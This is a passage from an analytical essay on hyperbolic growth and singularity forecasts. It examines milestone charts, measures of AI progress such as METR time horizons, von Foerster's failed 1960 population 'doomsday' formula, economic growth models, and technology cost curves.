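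Part of the confusion comes from whether people measure time in years or in milestones. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis fits an exponential to the same dates, but his horizontal axis shows the number of the milestone instead of the year. In his fit, the change per milestone grows by a factor of 2.1 at each step, so the gaps between milestones shrink by the same factor. Gaps that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite time, as the doubling times did in the earlier worked example. A process that is exponential in the number of milestones therefore goes to infinity at a finite date when it is plotted against years.

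In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on The Technium, Kelly objects that the chart would have pointed to "now" whenever somebody drew it. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line to the present, where it reached zero. Kelly argues that a Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in 1800 would have found the singularity arriving in 1800. Kurzweil replied that extending a line on such a chart is invalid because time is on a logarithmic scale, and that he meant only to show that change had accelerated.

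Kelly is right only if each generation makes its own list. If the milestones were fixed facts that followed Korotayev's formula, Franklin's dots would have departed from the straight line, because the gaps between milestones would have levelled off at about 110 years near his own time. He could then have worked out that the singularity was still more than two centuries away. His chart would have put the singularity at 1800 only if he had filled the preceding decades with milestones that later compilers left out.

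Compilers may well do this. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether such trends were real or came from connecting an arbitrary selection of milestones. By 2012 Modis had similar doubts about his own list. He wrote that people remember recent events better than distant ones, and that this alone would be enough to explain the pattern. An acquaintance had told him that he should have included Facebook, which she thought as important as the internet, but he wondered whether anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years.

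The list is divided unevenly. One milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion, in which most major groups of animals appeared, with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, a span of some 200 million years. But radio and the car belong to one milestone, and the transistor and nuclear energy to another 50 years later.

Modis's procedure made such a result likely. He pooled 302 events from various timelines, sorted them into time intervals of logarithmic width, and took each peak in the count as a milestone. These intervals are very wide in the distant past and very narrow near the present, so the method merges old events that are millions of years apart while keeping recent events separate. He also defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all milestones are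 equally important. The "amount of change" is therefore a constant divided by the time until the next milestone, and contains no information beyond the dates.

The close fit doesn't validate the chart, because randomly chosen dates would also fit closely. Korotayev's hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates. If someone scattered 28 dates at random along a logarithmic time axis, from the big bang to five years ago, and plotted the gaps as Kurzweil does, a straight line would typically account for about 97% of the variation. The dates span more than nine powers of ten, and the random scatter is small by comparison. Peaks in a logarithmic count can't lie very close together, so Modis's procedure would produce dates more evenly spaced on that axis than random ones.

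#### The reply from independent lists

Kurzweil's main defence is that several sources show the same trend. He plotted 15 lists together and described them as independent. Modis, who had collected the data, says only 12 were. Modis had supplied the dates for one list himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. According to his earlier review, Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of 13 of the others. One source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class.

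Kurzweil also replied to Lanier in *One Half an Argument*, where he maintained that the trends become clearer as he adds more points, and gave computing devices as an example. That is a good answer for computers, because adding a machine to a chart of speed per dollar doesn't move the other points. But adding a milestone to the countdown splits an existing gap in two, so the choice of events changes the values on the vertical axis.

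Better evidence comes from the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who compiled his list without knowing about Modis's. Korotayev compared their references and found no shared sources. The lists differ considerably, especially between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, yet Panov's fits almost the same formula, with a numerator of 1.886 and a singularity in 2027. Korotayev thinks this agreement points to a real regularity in the history of life and civilisation.

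The agreement rules out the possibility that one author picked events to suit a curve, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by both authors, who were looking back from about the year 2000. If people divide the past more finely the nearer it is to them, two compilers will produce similar lines even when they choose different events, as these two did. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since nobody thinks a typical century of the Stone Age brought as much new technology as the 20th century. We can't tell from the lists how much of the curve's shape comes from real acceleration and how much from perspective.

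The agreement on the date is less impressive than it looks, because the last few gaps mostly determine the date. Moving t* by 30 years changes the predicted gap after the invention of agriculture by only 15 years in more than 5,000, so ancient events have almost no influence. Panov's final gap runs from the information revolution, which he dates to 1950, to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Multiplying those 41 years by his numerator gives 77 years, and 77 years after 1950 is 2027. The date therefore depends heavily on whether that collapse belongs in the same series as events like the rise of the mammals.

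Comparing lists made centuries apart would be a proper test. If an educated person's list from 1800 also gave a date of about 2029, the regularity would be hard to dismiss, but if it gave a date in the early 1800s, Kelly would be right. A weaker test is to check forecasts. Korotayev's formula implies about five new milestones between 2000 and the end of 2026. Even if we count modern AI as one, it is hard to name four others comparable to the single milestone on Modis's list that combines printing, the European discovery of America and the scientific method.

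In his update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis considers the matter settled because the exponential fit predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he says none appeared. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. But without a rule for what counts as a milestone, a defender of the exponential could count the smartphone or the first large language models. The missed dates are therefore weak evidence against the exponential, and the original line was weak evidence for it for the same reason.

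### One kind of progress, several curves

For AI, the difficulty is the measure itself. People disagree about what intelligence is. Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them, a problem that gets less attention.

Chess shows how much this matters. The formula for expected scores in the previous section implies that a lead of D Elo points corresponds to odds of 10^(D/400) to 1. Elo is thus a logarithm of the odds. Imagine a program that gains 50 Elo points every year and starts 200 points behind a fixed opponent:

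| Year | Elo lead | Odds against the opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -200 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 12 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | 600 | 32 | 97% |

The Elo column rises in a straight line, the odds column grows exponentially, by a third every year, and the expected score follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. A journalist could truthfully report steady progress, explosive progress or a plateau. Ord notes that papers have described chess as an exception to fast progress in AI because its improvement is only linear, though that linear trend depends on using Elo. The right column depends on the purpose, since a gambler needs the odds and a tournament organiser needs the expected score.

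The same question matters more for the time horizon. METR estimates an AI system's horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and having the system attempt the same tasks. The system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and its time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to the results falls to 50%. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are therefore the skilled person's working time, not the system's.

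Ord compares this with the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how long a machine typically runs before it breaks down. A simple model makes the likeness exact. Suppose that for every hour of human work in a task, the system has the same chance of getting through without a fatal mistake. If that chance is R, the system's horizon in hours is

ln(0.5)/ln(R)

At 90% reliability per hour the horizon is 6.6 hours, at 99% it is 69 hours, and at 99.9% it is 693 hours. At 100% it is infinite, because the system never fails. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% would cut every horizon to about a third and leave the shape of the curve unchanged.

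Now suppose reliability rises from 90% to 100% by one percentage point a month. The horizon grows from 6.6 hours to 13.5 after five months and 69 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. This is very nearly a hyperbola with p = 2, because the failure rate is roughly the reciprocal of the horizon and falls in a straight line to zero. The infinity resembles the coordinate singularity at a black hole's event horizon, since it disappears on the reliability scale, where the system gains its last percentage point at the same rate as the others.

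If the failure rate instead halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at the same intervals, so it grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. This model leaves out that some tasks are hard at any length and that a system can notice and repair its own mistakes. Still, it shows why an accelerating time horizon need not mean that anything else about the system is accelerating. Only data can show which curve the measured horizons follow.

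An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, however long. This would be a remarkable achievement, but Ord cautions against equating it with unlimited intelligence. The system might still lack creativity or learn poorly from experience or from few examples. Another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power, or solve much harder ones.

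### What survives a change of measure

Changing the measure can change much about a growth curve, but not everything. Suppose that capability on some scale grows as a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. The growth is superexponential on the original scale, exponential after taking the logarithm, and linear after taking the logarithm again. A claim that AI progress is superexponential is therefore incomplete until the speaker names the scale.

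Taking logarithms can't remove a finite-time singularity. The hyperbola from the earlier worked comparison reaches 10, 100 and 1,000 at years 9, 9.9 and 9.99, and its base-10 logarithms at those times are 1, 2 and 3. The logarithms rise far more slowly, but they still pass every bound before year 10, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. Ord calls two measures similar when neither can grow without bound unless the other does too, so a singularity on one appears on the other at the same date.

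A bounded measure does remove it. If A is the quantity on that same hyperbola, 1 - 1/A rises in a straight line from zero at the start to 50% at year 5 and 100% at year 10, when A becomes infinite. In chess, a program that beat a fixed opponent in every game would have infinite odds and, by the formula, an infinite Elo lead, because the logarithm of infinite odds is also infinite. But its expected score would be 100%.

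Conversely, a change of measure can create a singularity from progress that simply finishes. If the share of children in a school who can swim rises steadily to 100%, the number of swimmers per non-swimmer goes to infinity on the day the last child learns, even though all that happens that day is that one more child can swim.

A real kink also remains when the measure changes. If growth abruptly rises from 2% to 10% a year, the odds, their logarithm and a percentage score all change slope on the same date, though the change may be too small to detect in a percentage score near its ceiling.

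AI researchers have no measure of capability comparable to physicists' measure of curvature, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Ord gives the example of effective compute, the computing power available to an AI system after allowing for more efficient algorithms. Even unlimited effective compute might not make a system good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and performance on other problems might level off. Effective compute could then go to infinity at t* while a broader measure of ability stayed finite. In that case, t* would be the date by which AI had effectively solved the problems that more computing power can solve.

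## World population and output: a hyperbola that fitted and then failed

World population is the best historical test of hyperbolic growth. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois, appeared in *Science* in November 1960. It presented a formula that fitted about two thousand years of population estimates and predicted that the number of people would become infinite on the date in the title. That date has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people (DeGeurin 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

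### The doomsday formula

In the ordinary model of an animal population, crowding slows growth and the total follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions, and if the links between them become strong enough, the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might also be a more capable one, so that living conditions improve as numbers rise. The authors therefore let the growth rate, which they called productivity, increase with the population N:

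growth rate = a₀N^(1/k)

The constants a₀ and k have to be estimated from data. Multiplying both sides by N gives the growth equation with p = 1 + 1/k. Since p is above 1 for any positive k, the assumption guarantees a finite-time singularity, and the data affect only its date.

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after throwing out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was

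N = (1.79 × 10^11)/(2026.87 - t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The exponent of 0.99 makes p equal to 2.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The authors gave a margin of error of 5.5 years for the date, about 8% for the number on top and 1% for the exponent.

Read literally, 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. But the margin of error of 5.5 years either way runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032, so the choice of a day was a joke, as the population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The New York Times reported at the time that von Foerster had searched the middle of that range for a suitable date and found a Friday the 13th, according to the account reposted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper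 Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026).

The authors were more serious about population control. They argued that technology had always kept up with the number of people to feed, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to project a fixed model forward, and to press people to act before finite resources forced a change. The historian MacEachern (2026), who studied von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, finds his intentions harder to determine because he stayed deadpan even in his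 replies to critics.

The formula was already wrong about parts of the past. The original paper noted that the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which is long before the universe existed. Even within the period used for the fit, it gives about 95 million people for the year 1, whereas Johansen and Sornette cite an estimate of roughly 300 million for 2,000 years ago.

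"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also reassured readers that it was extrapolating only 4% beyond its last observation, about 68 years on top of 1,958. Measured in doublings, the extrapolation was enormous, because the paper's formula has the population doubling fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1958, and infinitely many times in the 68 or so years after that.

### When the fit failed

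The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times too high |

Articles published in the autumn of 2026 give different dates for the formula's failure. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), also by MacEachern, puts it around 1993. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) says that the model tracked population closely until the late 1970s, but that the link between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s.

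The dates differ because totals respond slowly to a change in the growth rate. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, by Roodman's figures, when the formula gave only 1.7%. Actual growth then slowed while the formula's kept rising, and the two rates crossed in the mid-1970s. By then the world had about 450 million more people than the formula predicted, and the formula's total did not catch up until about 1993.

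The formula's population totals stayed fairly accurate for a quarter of a century after the growth rate began to fall. The error in the total was smaller in 1990 than in 1960, even though the population grew by about 1.7% in 1990 and the formula required 2.7%. Someone who checked only the total might have concluded that the formula was improving. By 2020 the formula required growth of 15.5%, against an actual rate of about 1%.

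Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues wanted from their "peoplo-stat". Some governments coerced parents, most notoriously China's, but in most countries birth rates fell without central control. The rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s was a temporary phase in which medicine and sanitation had cut death rates but birth rates were still high. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted on Slashdot, calls the failed forecast a cautionary tale about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances".

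The formula could not have lasted even if nobody had chosen smaller families. Demographers pointed out soon after publication that a population can't double in less time than a pregnancy takes. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the formula implied a doubling every six months by the end of 2025. Real populations reach their limit at much slower growth rates. Kenya's grew by nearly 4% a year around 1980, among the fastest rates that births alone have produced in any sizeable country, and the formula passes 4% for the whole world in 2002. A careful reader in 1960 could therefore have named a date by which the formula had to fail. It failed about three decades before that date because people chose to have fewer children, which the model didn't account for.

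### Kremer's mechanism

Von Foerster's "coalition against nature" was only a sketch of why more people should mean faster growth. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer supplied a full model, with one part about food and one about ideas.

Let T be the level of technology and suppose that the amount of land is fixed. Output is then

T × N^α

with α between 0 and 1, because doubling the number of people on the same land less than doubles the harvest. Whenever output per person rises above subsistence, more children survive, and the population grows until output per person is back where it was. Better technology therefore ends up as more people, not richer ones. If α is 2/3, for example, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

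The other part concerns where technology comes from. Each person has some small chance of a useful idea. Only one family can farm a given field, but everyone can use the same idea, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. If technology grows at a rate gN, where g is a constant, the two parts combine into

dN/dt = gN²/(1 - α)

This is the growth equation with p = 2, almost exactly the exponent von Foerster and his co-authors had found by fitting a curve.

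Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years and found that growth rates had broadly risen with population. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds the same roughly linear relationship for both population and output. Kremer also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut five regions off from one another. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had. The connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, had died out. This evidence is suggestive, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

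The relationship has weakened since Kremer published. TechSpot reports that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 reduces the association between population size and growth. The extra years are a tiny part of a million-year record, but they contain by far the largest populations, so they strongly affect the result.

### Roodman's random histories

Roodman fitted a similar model to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he considers output a better guide than population to how much a society can innovate. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, and ends at $74 trillion in 2019.

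A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation, using the same branch of mathematics that economists use to price stock options. Each run of the model produces a different history. In one of his 20 sample runs, output goes to infinity by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't done so by 5000 CE. When he ran the model 10,000 times, actual history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories.

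Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but the fitted model makes it all but certain. Starting from the world economy of 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and a 1 in 10^69 probability that output never becomes infinite. That probability assumes the equation is right, so it is not evidence that the economy will keep following the equation.

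Roodman also tested whether the model could predict each observation from the data before it. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predicted distribution, and the four observations since 1990 were all low. These runs of misses on the same side count against the model, because a correct model should miss in both directions at random. The industrial revolution was too sudden for a single smooth process with shocks, and recent growth has been too slow and too steady.

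In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he reports that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources that the economy can use up. An explosion can then turn into a collapse. He takes the long record as evidence that the world economy is unstable, and he doesn't conclude that steady growth is the safe forecast. The claim that the economy is unstable is weaker and easier to defend than a predicted date of 2047.

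### One curve or several steps

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a different account in 2000, describing economic history as a sequence of exponential modes, each with its own constant growth rate. In his fit, the world economy doubled about every 220,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 6 years or so once industry fully takes over.

A sum of exponential growth modes can look like a hyperbola because its growth rate is the average of the modes' rates, weighted by each mode's share of output. As the faster mode's share increases, the average rises, so growth is superexponential during the changeover. But the growth rate can never exceed that of the fastest mode, and output stays finite at every date. Growth speeds up again only if a new mode appears. Hanson suggested that one might appear within a century. If it sped up growth by a factor similar to the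 last two, the economy would double in days or weeks, but two earlier transitions are very little evidence for the size of a third. Growth in the industrial mode has also been slower than expected so far, with world output taking 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

To choose between a single hyperbolic curve and a series of separate jumps, we need to know whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that nobody knows. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also found that the better of several archaeological datasets were, if anything, slightly at odds with a hyperbola. Growth did speed up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a one-off jump explains this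 at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers.

A rough calculation shows how little the early figures can tell us. Take Roodman's 4 million people for 10,000 BCE and 600 million for about 1600, and vary the estimate for the year 1 by a factor of 1.5 in each direction:

| Population in year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Growth per year, year 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 0.039% | 0.069% |
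| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.043% |
| 450 million | 0.047% | 0.018% |

Growth accelerates in the top row, stays constant in the middle row and slows in the bottom row. An error of that size is entirely plausible for a period with so few censuses. Von Foerster's formula requires growth of almost 0.1% a year between the years 1 and 1600, more than any of the three rows allows.

One of Garfinkel's critics, in a comment on the essay, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but didn't think this favoured a series of jumps. Three exponentials have more adjustable constants than one hyperbola, so they should fit better, but they fit the period since 1500 badly. That period has the best data, and growth accelerated through most of it. The critic added that people believe in sudden revolutions largely because of the same kind of folklore that Garfinkel distrusts in the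 population figures. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

In another reply, a commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether p equals 2, when any value above 1 produces a singularity. The commenter estimated p at about 1.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, which implies a singularity but doesn't determine its date. World output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, and at that rate, with p = 1.55, a smooth hyperbola reaches infinity in the late 2060s. Roodman's fit to the whole series gives 2047, and Johansen and Sornette's analysis of population and economic data gave 2052, plus or minus 10 years. When the growth rate stays level instead of rising, the forecast date moves later every year.

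#### A hyperbola that starts in 1700

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) re-examined the population record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 by plotting the reciprocal of the population, which falls in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic with p = 2. The plot is straight only from about 1700. Before that, he finds that the population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years, and that growth then slowly accelerated. If that slow acceleration had continued unchanged, there would now be about 0.8 billion people, a tenth of the actual number.

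Around 1693, the reciprocal starts to fall about four times as steeply, which is a real kink rather than a knee. Yakovenko attributes it to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000, but this is weak evidence of a cause, since many things rose together in those centuries. The kink itself is better supported than his early phases, which depend on the kind of reconstructed figures that Garfinkel criticises. It suggests that von Foerster and his co-authors fitted one curve to at least two different processes.

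Yakovenko's hyperbola for the years from 1700 onwards reaches infinity in 2030. He argues that it had to fail once the time left until then became comparable to a human lifetime, because a population can't transform itself much faster than its members live and die. A claim that growth is hyperbolic over a finite range needs a limit of this sort, but he proposed it after the hyperbola had failed. He also dates the end of the hyperbolic period to 2000, which seems too late. His curve fits the later data only because he adds a braking term. Without that term, it gives about 3.6 billion people for 1960 and 6.4 billion for 1990, both around 20% too high.

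Once again, a formula that describes three centuries well has predicted the next few years badly. His curve with the brake peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion people. The world has already passed that number and is still growing, and the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

### Tests on recent economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in modern economic statistics. He asked whether cheap computing could push the whole economy into accelerating growth. The answer depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, such as workers. If the replacement is easy, businesses will use more computing as it gets cheaper, computing's share of the economy will rise, and growth will speed up. If it isn't, scarce inputs will limit growth however cheap computing becomes.

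If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be accelerating, and a rising share of income should be going to capital, especially to computers and software. Nordhaus found that capital's share had been rising, but slowly, and that productivity growth was not accelerating. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

Roodman's run of low observations since 1990 supports the same conclusion. Both results come from an economy in which people still did nearly all the research, and Nordhaus's data end before the AI boom of the 2020s. Nordhaus's tests are useful because anyone can repeat them as new statistics come in. But they would give a late warning if AI first sped up research inside a few companies and affected the wider economy only years later.

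### The loop that broke

In an essay published in 2019, the blogger Scott Alexander offered an explanation that connects the failure of the population formula to the slowdown in economic growth. His argument runs as follows:

1. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas.
2. This loop made growth hyperbolic.
3. Around 1960 the loop broke, because people who became richer no longer had more children.
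4. AI that can do research would let people turn wealth into researchers again, by building more machines.
5. So growth could become hyperbolic again.

In Kremer's model, if the population stops responding to technology and stays constant, technology grows at the constant rate gN, and hyperbolic growth becomes exponential. Machines had already replaced a great deal of human labour by 1960, but as Alexander points out, a tractor can't invent anything. Industry therefore increased output without increasing the number of inventors.

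Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, accepts much the same explanation. He argues that growth theory and falling birth rates can together explain both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth of recent times. But he also notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, even though world population kept accelerating for roughly 90 of them. If more people always meant faster progress, growth in those economies should have sped up until the 1960s.

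The usual way to fix the model is to assume that ideas get harder to find. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that in the most plausible models, the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth exponential. These models don't predict that growth should have sped up after 1880. They still allow superexponential growth if more output leads to more people, so Alexander's loop can still work, but only if the extra researchers arrive fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of the problems.

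Alexander's conclusion therefore depends on several conditions. The loop must have driven past growth, which remains uncertain given Garfinkel's doubts about the early data, and its failure must be the main reason growth stopped accelerating. AI systems must be able to do all the work that produces new ideas, because the number of people will still limit the pace if any essential part needs them. It must also remain possible to turn money into more and better AI researchers, which takes chips, electricity and time. Finally, the gain from those researchers must exceed the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Population history can't show whether this last condition will hold, because the exponent of 2 came from people farming, having children and sharing inventions, and it need not apply to machines.

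## Technologies that improved by compounding

Engineers have built feedback loops too. Computers help people design better computers, and cheaper solar panels attract more buyers, whose orders pay for larger factories that make panels even cheaper. Measurements of these loops are far more reliable than population estimates for 10,000 BCE. The table covers chips, solar panels and DNA sequencing, along with aircraft speed, which levelled off. The last column shows how long each figure took to double or, for prices and costs, to halve.

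| Technology | Period | Change | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a leading chip | 1971–2022 | 2,300 to 80 billion | 2.0 years |
| Price of solar panels per watt | 1976–2019 | $106 to $0.38 | 5.3 years |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | 2001–2007 | $95 million to $7 million | 1.6 years |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | 2007–2011 | $7 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
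| Cost of sequencing a human genome | 2011–2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 2.7 years |
| Official air speed record | 1906–1913 | 41 to 204 km/h | 3 years |
| Official air speed record | 1913–1976 | 204 to 3,530 km/h | 15 years |
| Official air speed record | 1976–2026 | 3,530 km/h | no change |

### Four records

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and the forecast became known as Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, but about six of them came from making the chip bigger, so density doubled every 2.7 years.

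Each generation of chips gave engineers faster computers and better design software for the next, and sales paid for new factories. The factories kept getting more expensive. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011) cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years. Some kinds of improvement have nearly stopped. A processor's clock rate, the number of steps it takes per second, rose from about 740,000 in 1971 to 3.8 billion in 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 billion, because higher rates make chips overheat. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead.

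The price of solar panels fell by about 12% a year for 43 years, with a pause in the 2000s when purified silicon ran short. This compounding improvement required subsidies, chiefly in Japan, Germany and China, as well as silicon and factories, because for decades solar power cost too much to compete unaided. The improvement continues. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for about 10 cents a watt, often at a loss, and solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity. Efficiency is closer to its limit than price is. An ordinary silicon cell can turn at most about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and good panels already convert more than 22%.

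The sequencing figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Around the start of 2008, its laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once on a single surface, and costs fell sharply. Cheaper sequencing brought in customers, whose money paid for better machines. Progress then slowed, as chemicals became a larger share of the cost and one company, Illumina, came to dominate the market. Costs halved about every 1.6 years between 2001 and 2007, and about every 5 months between 2007 and 2011. A hyperbola drawn exactly through the figures for those three years reaches zero cost in the spring of 2012, but a genome still cost more than $5,000 at the end of that year.

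Aircraft got faster because air forces, racing teams and airlines paid for better engines. A fast aircraft doesn't help anyone design a faster one, so gains in speed led to further gains only by attracting money. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. Airliners in 2026 cruise about as fast as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Concorde flew passengers at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel that only a few routes were profitable.

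### Moore's law and Wright's law

Applied to costs, Moore's law implies that they fall by a fixed percentage per year. Wright's law ties the fall to production instead. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The general formula is

C = C₁x^(-w)

where x is cumulative output, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and w measures how quickly costs respond to experience. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the share 1 - 2^(-w), so a 20% cut corresponds to w = 0.32. Between 1976 and 2019 the total capacity of all solar panels rose from 0.3 to about 580,000 megawatts, or 21 doublings, and the price fell by about 24% per doubling.

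If output grows exponentially, Moore's law and Wright's law give the same cost curve. Suppose cumulative output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%. Costs then fall by 20% every two years, as Moore's law predicts, and the cost figures alone can't show whether time or production was responsible. Sahal first pointed this out. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that the output of real technologies grows so close to exponentially that the two laws predict costs about equally well.

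Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions once output stops growing exponentially. A factory with constant yearly output takes one year to double its first year's total, two more years to double it again, and another four for the next doubling. Wright's law therefore predicts that its costs will fall more and more slowly, while Moore's law predicts no slowdown.

We can also use Wright's law to work out when a loop between price and sales becomes hyperbolic. Suppose prices follow costs, and a 1% price cut raises yearly sales by s%. Yearly output is then proportional to C^(-s), and because C is proportional to x^(-w), cumulative output obeys

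dx/dt = kx^(ws)

This is the growth equation with p = ws. With w = 0.32, p is above 1 only if s is above about 3.1, which would require buyers to respond very strongly to lower prices. If s is 2, p is 0.64, and cumulative output eventually grows with roughly the 2.8th power of time, which is slower than any exponential. So output can grow more slowly than exponentially even when every panel sold makes the next one cheaper. Subsidies and the world's growing demand for electricity also helped solar power grow.

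### Faster than exponential

The data on information technology cover a longer period. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested whether its growth was exponential. The paper used six measures that Koh and Magee had compiled: storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, calculations per second, and the cost of each. Five of the six series go back to the 19th century. The storage data run from punch cards to optical disks, and the calculation data from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. The paper kept only record performances, those that no earlier machine had matched.

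Koh and Magee had fitted exponentials. Nagy and colleagues fitted a curve that can grow faster or slower than an exponential:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is the date, α sets the level, β sets the pace, and λ sets the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. Differentiating the equation gives dy/dt = βy^(1-λ), which is the growth equation with p = 1 - λ, so a negative λ means hyperbolic growth. The fitting method also accounted for the tendency of neighbouring data points to deviate from the trend in the same direction, which a simple fit ignores. In all six series, λ was negative and the result was statistically significant.

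Each fitted hyperbola has a singular date t*, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to mean anything. The hyperbola was also compared with a broken exponential, which is two exponentials joined at a date chosen by the fitting procedure, and with Kurzweil's double exponential, which never reaches infinity. The comparison used a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable constants. The hyperbola scored worse than the broken exponential on five of the six measures and better than the double exponential on four, but the differences were too small to show which of the three was best. Only the plain exponential was clearly wrong. The curves nearly coincide over the period with data, but their extrapolations "diverge wildly".

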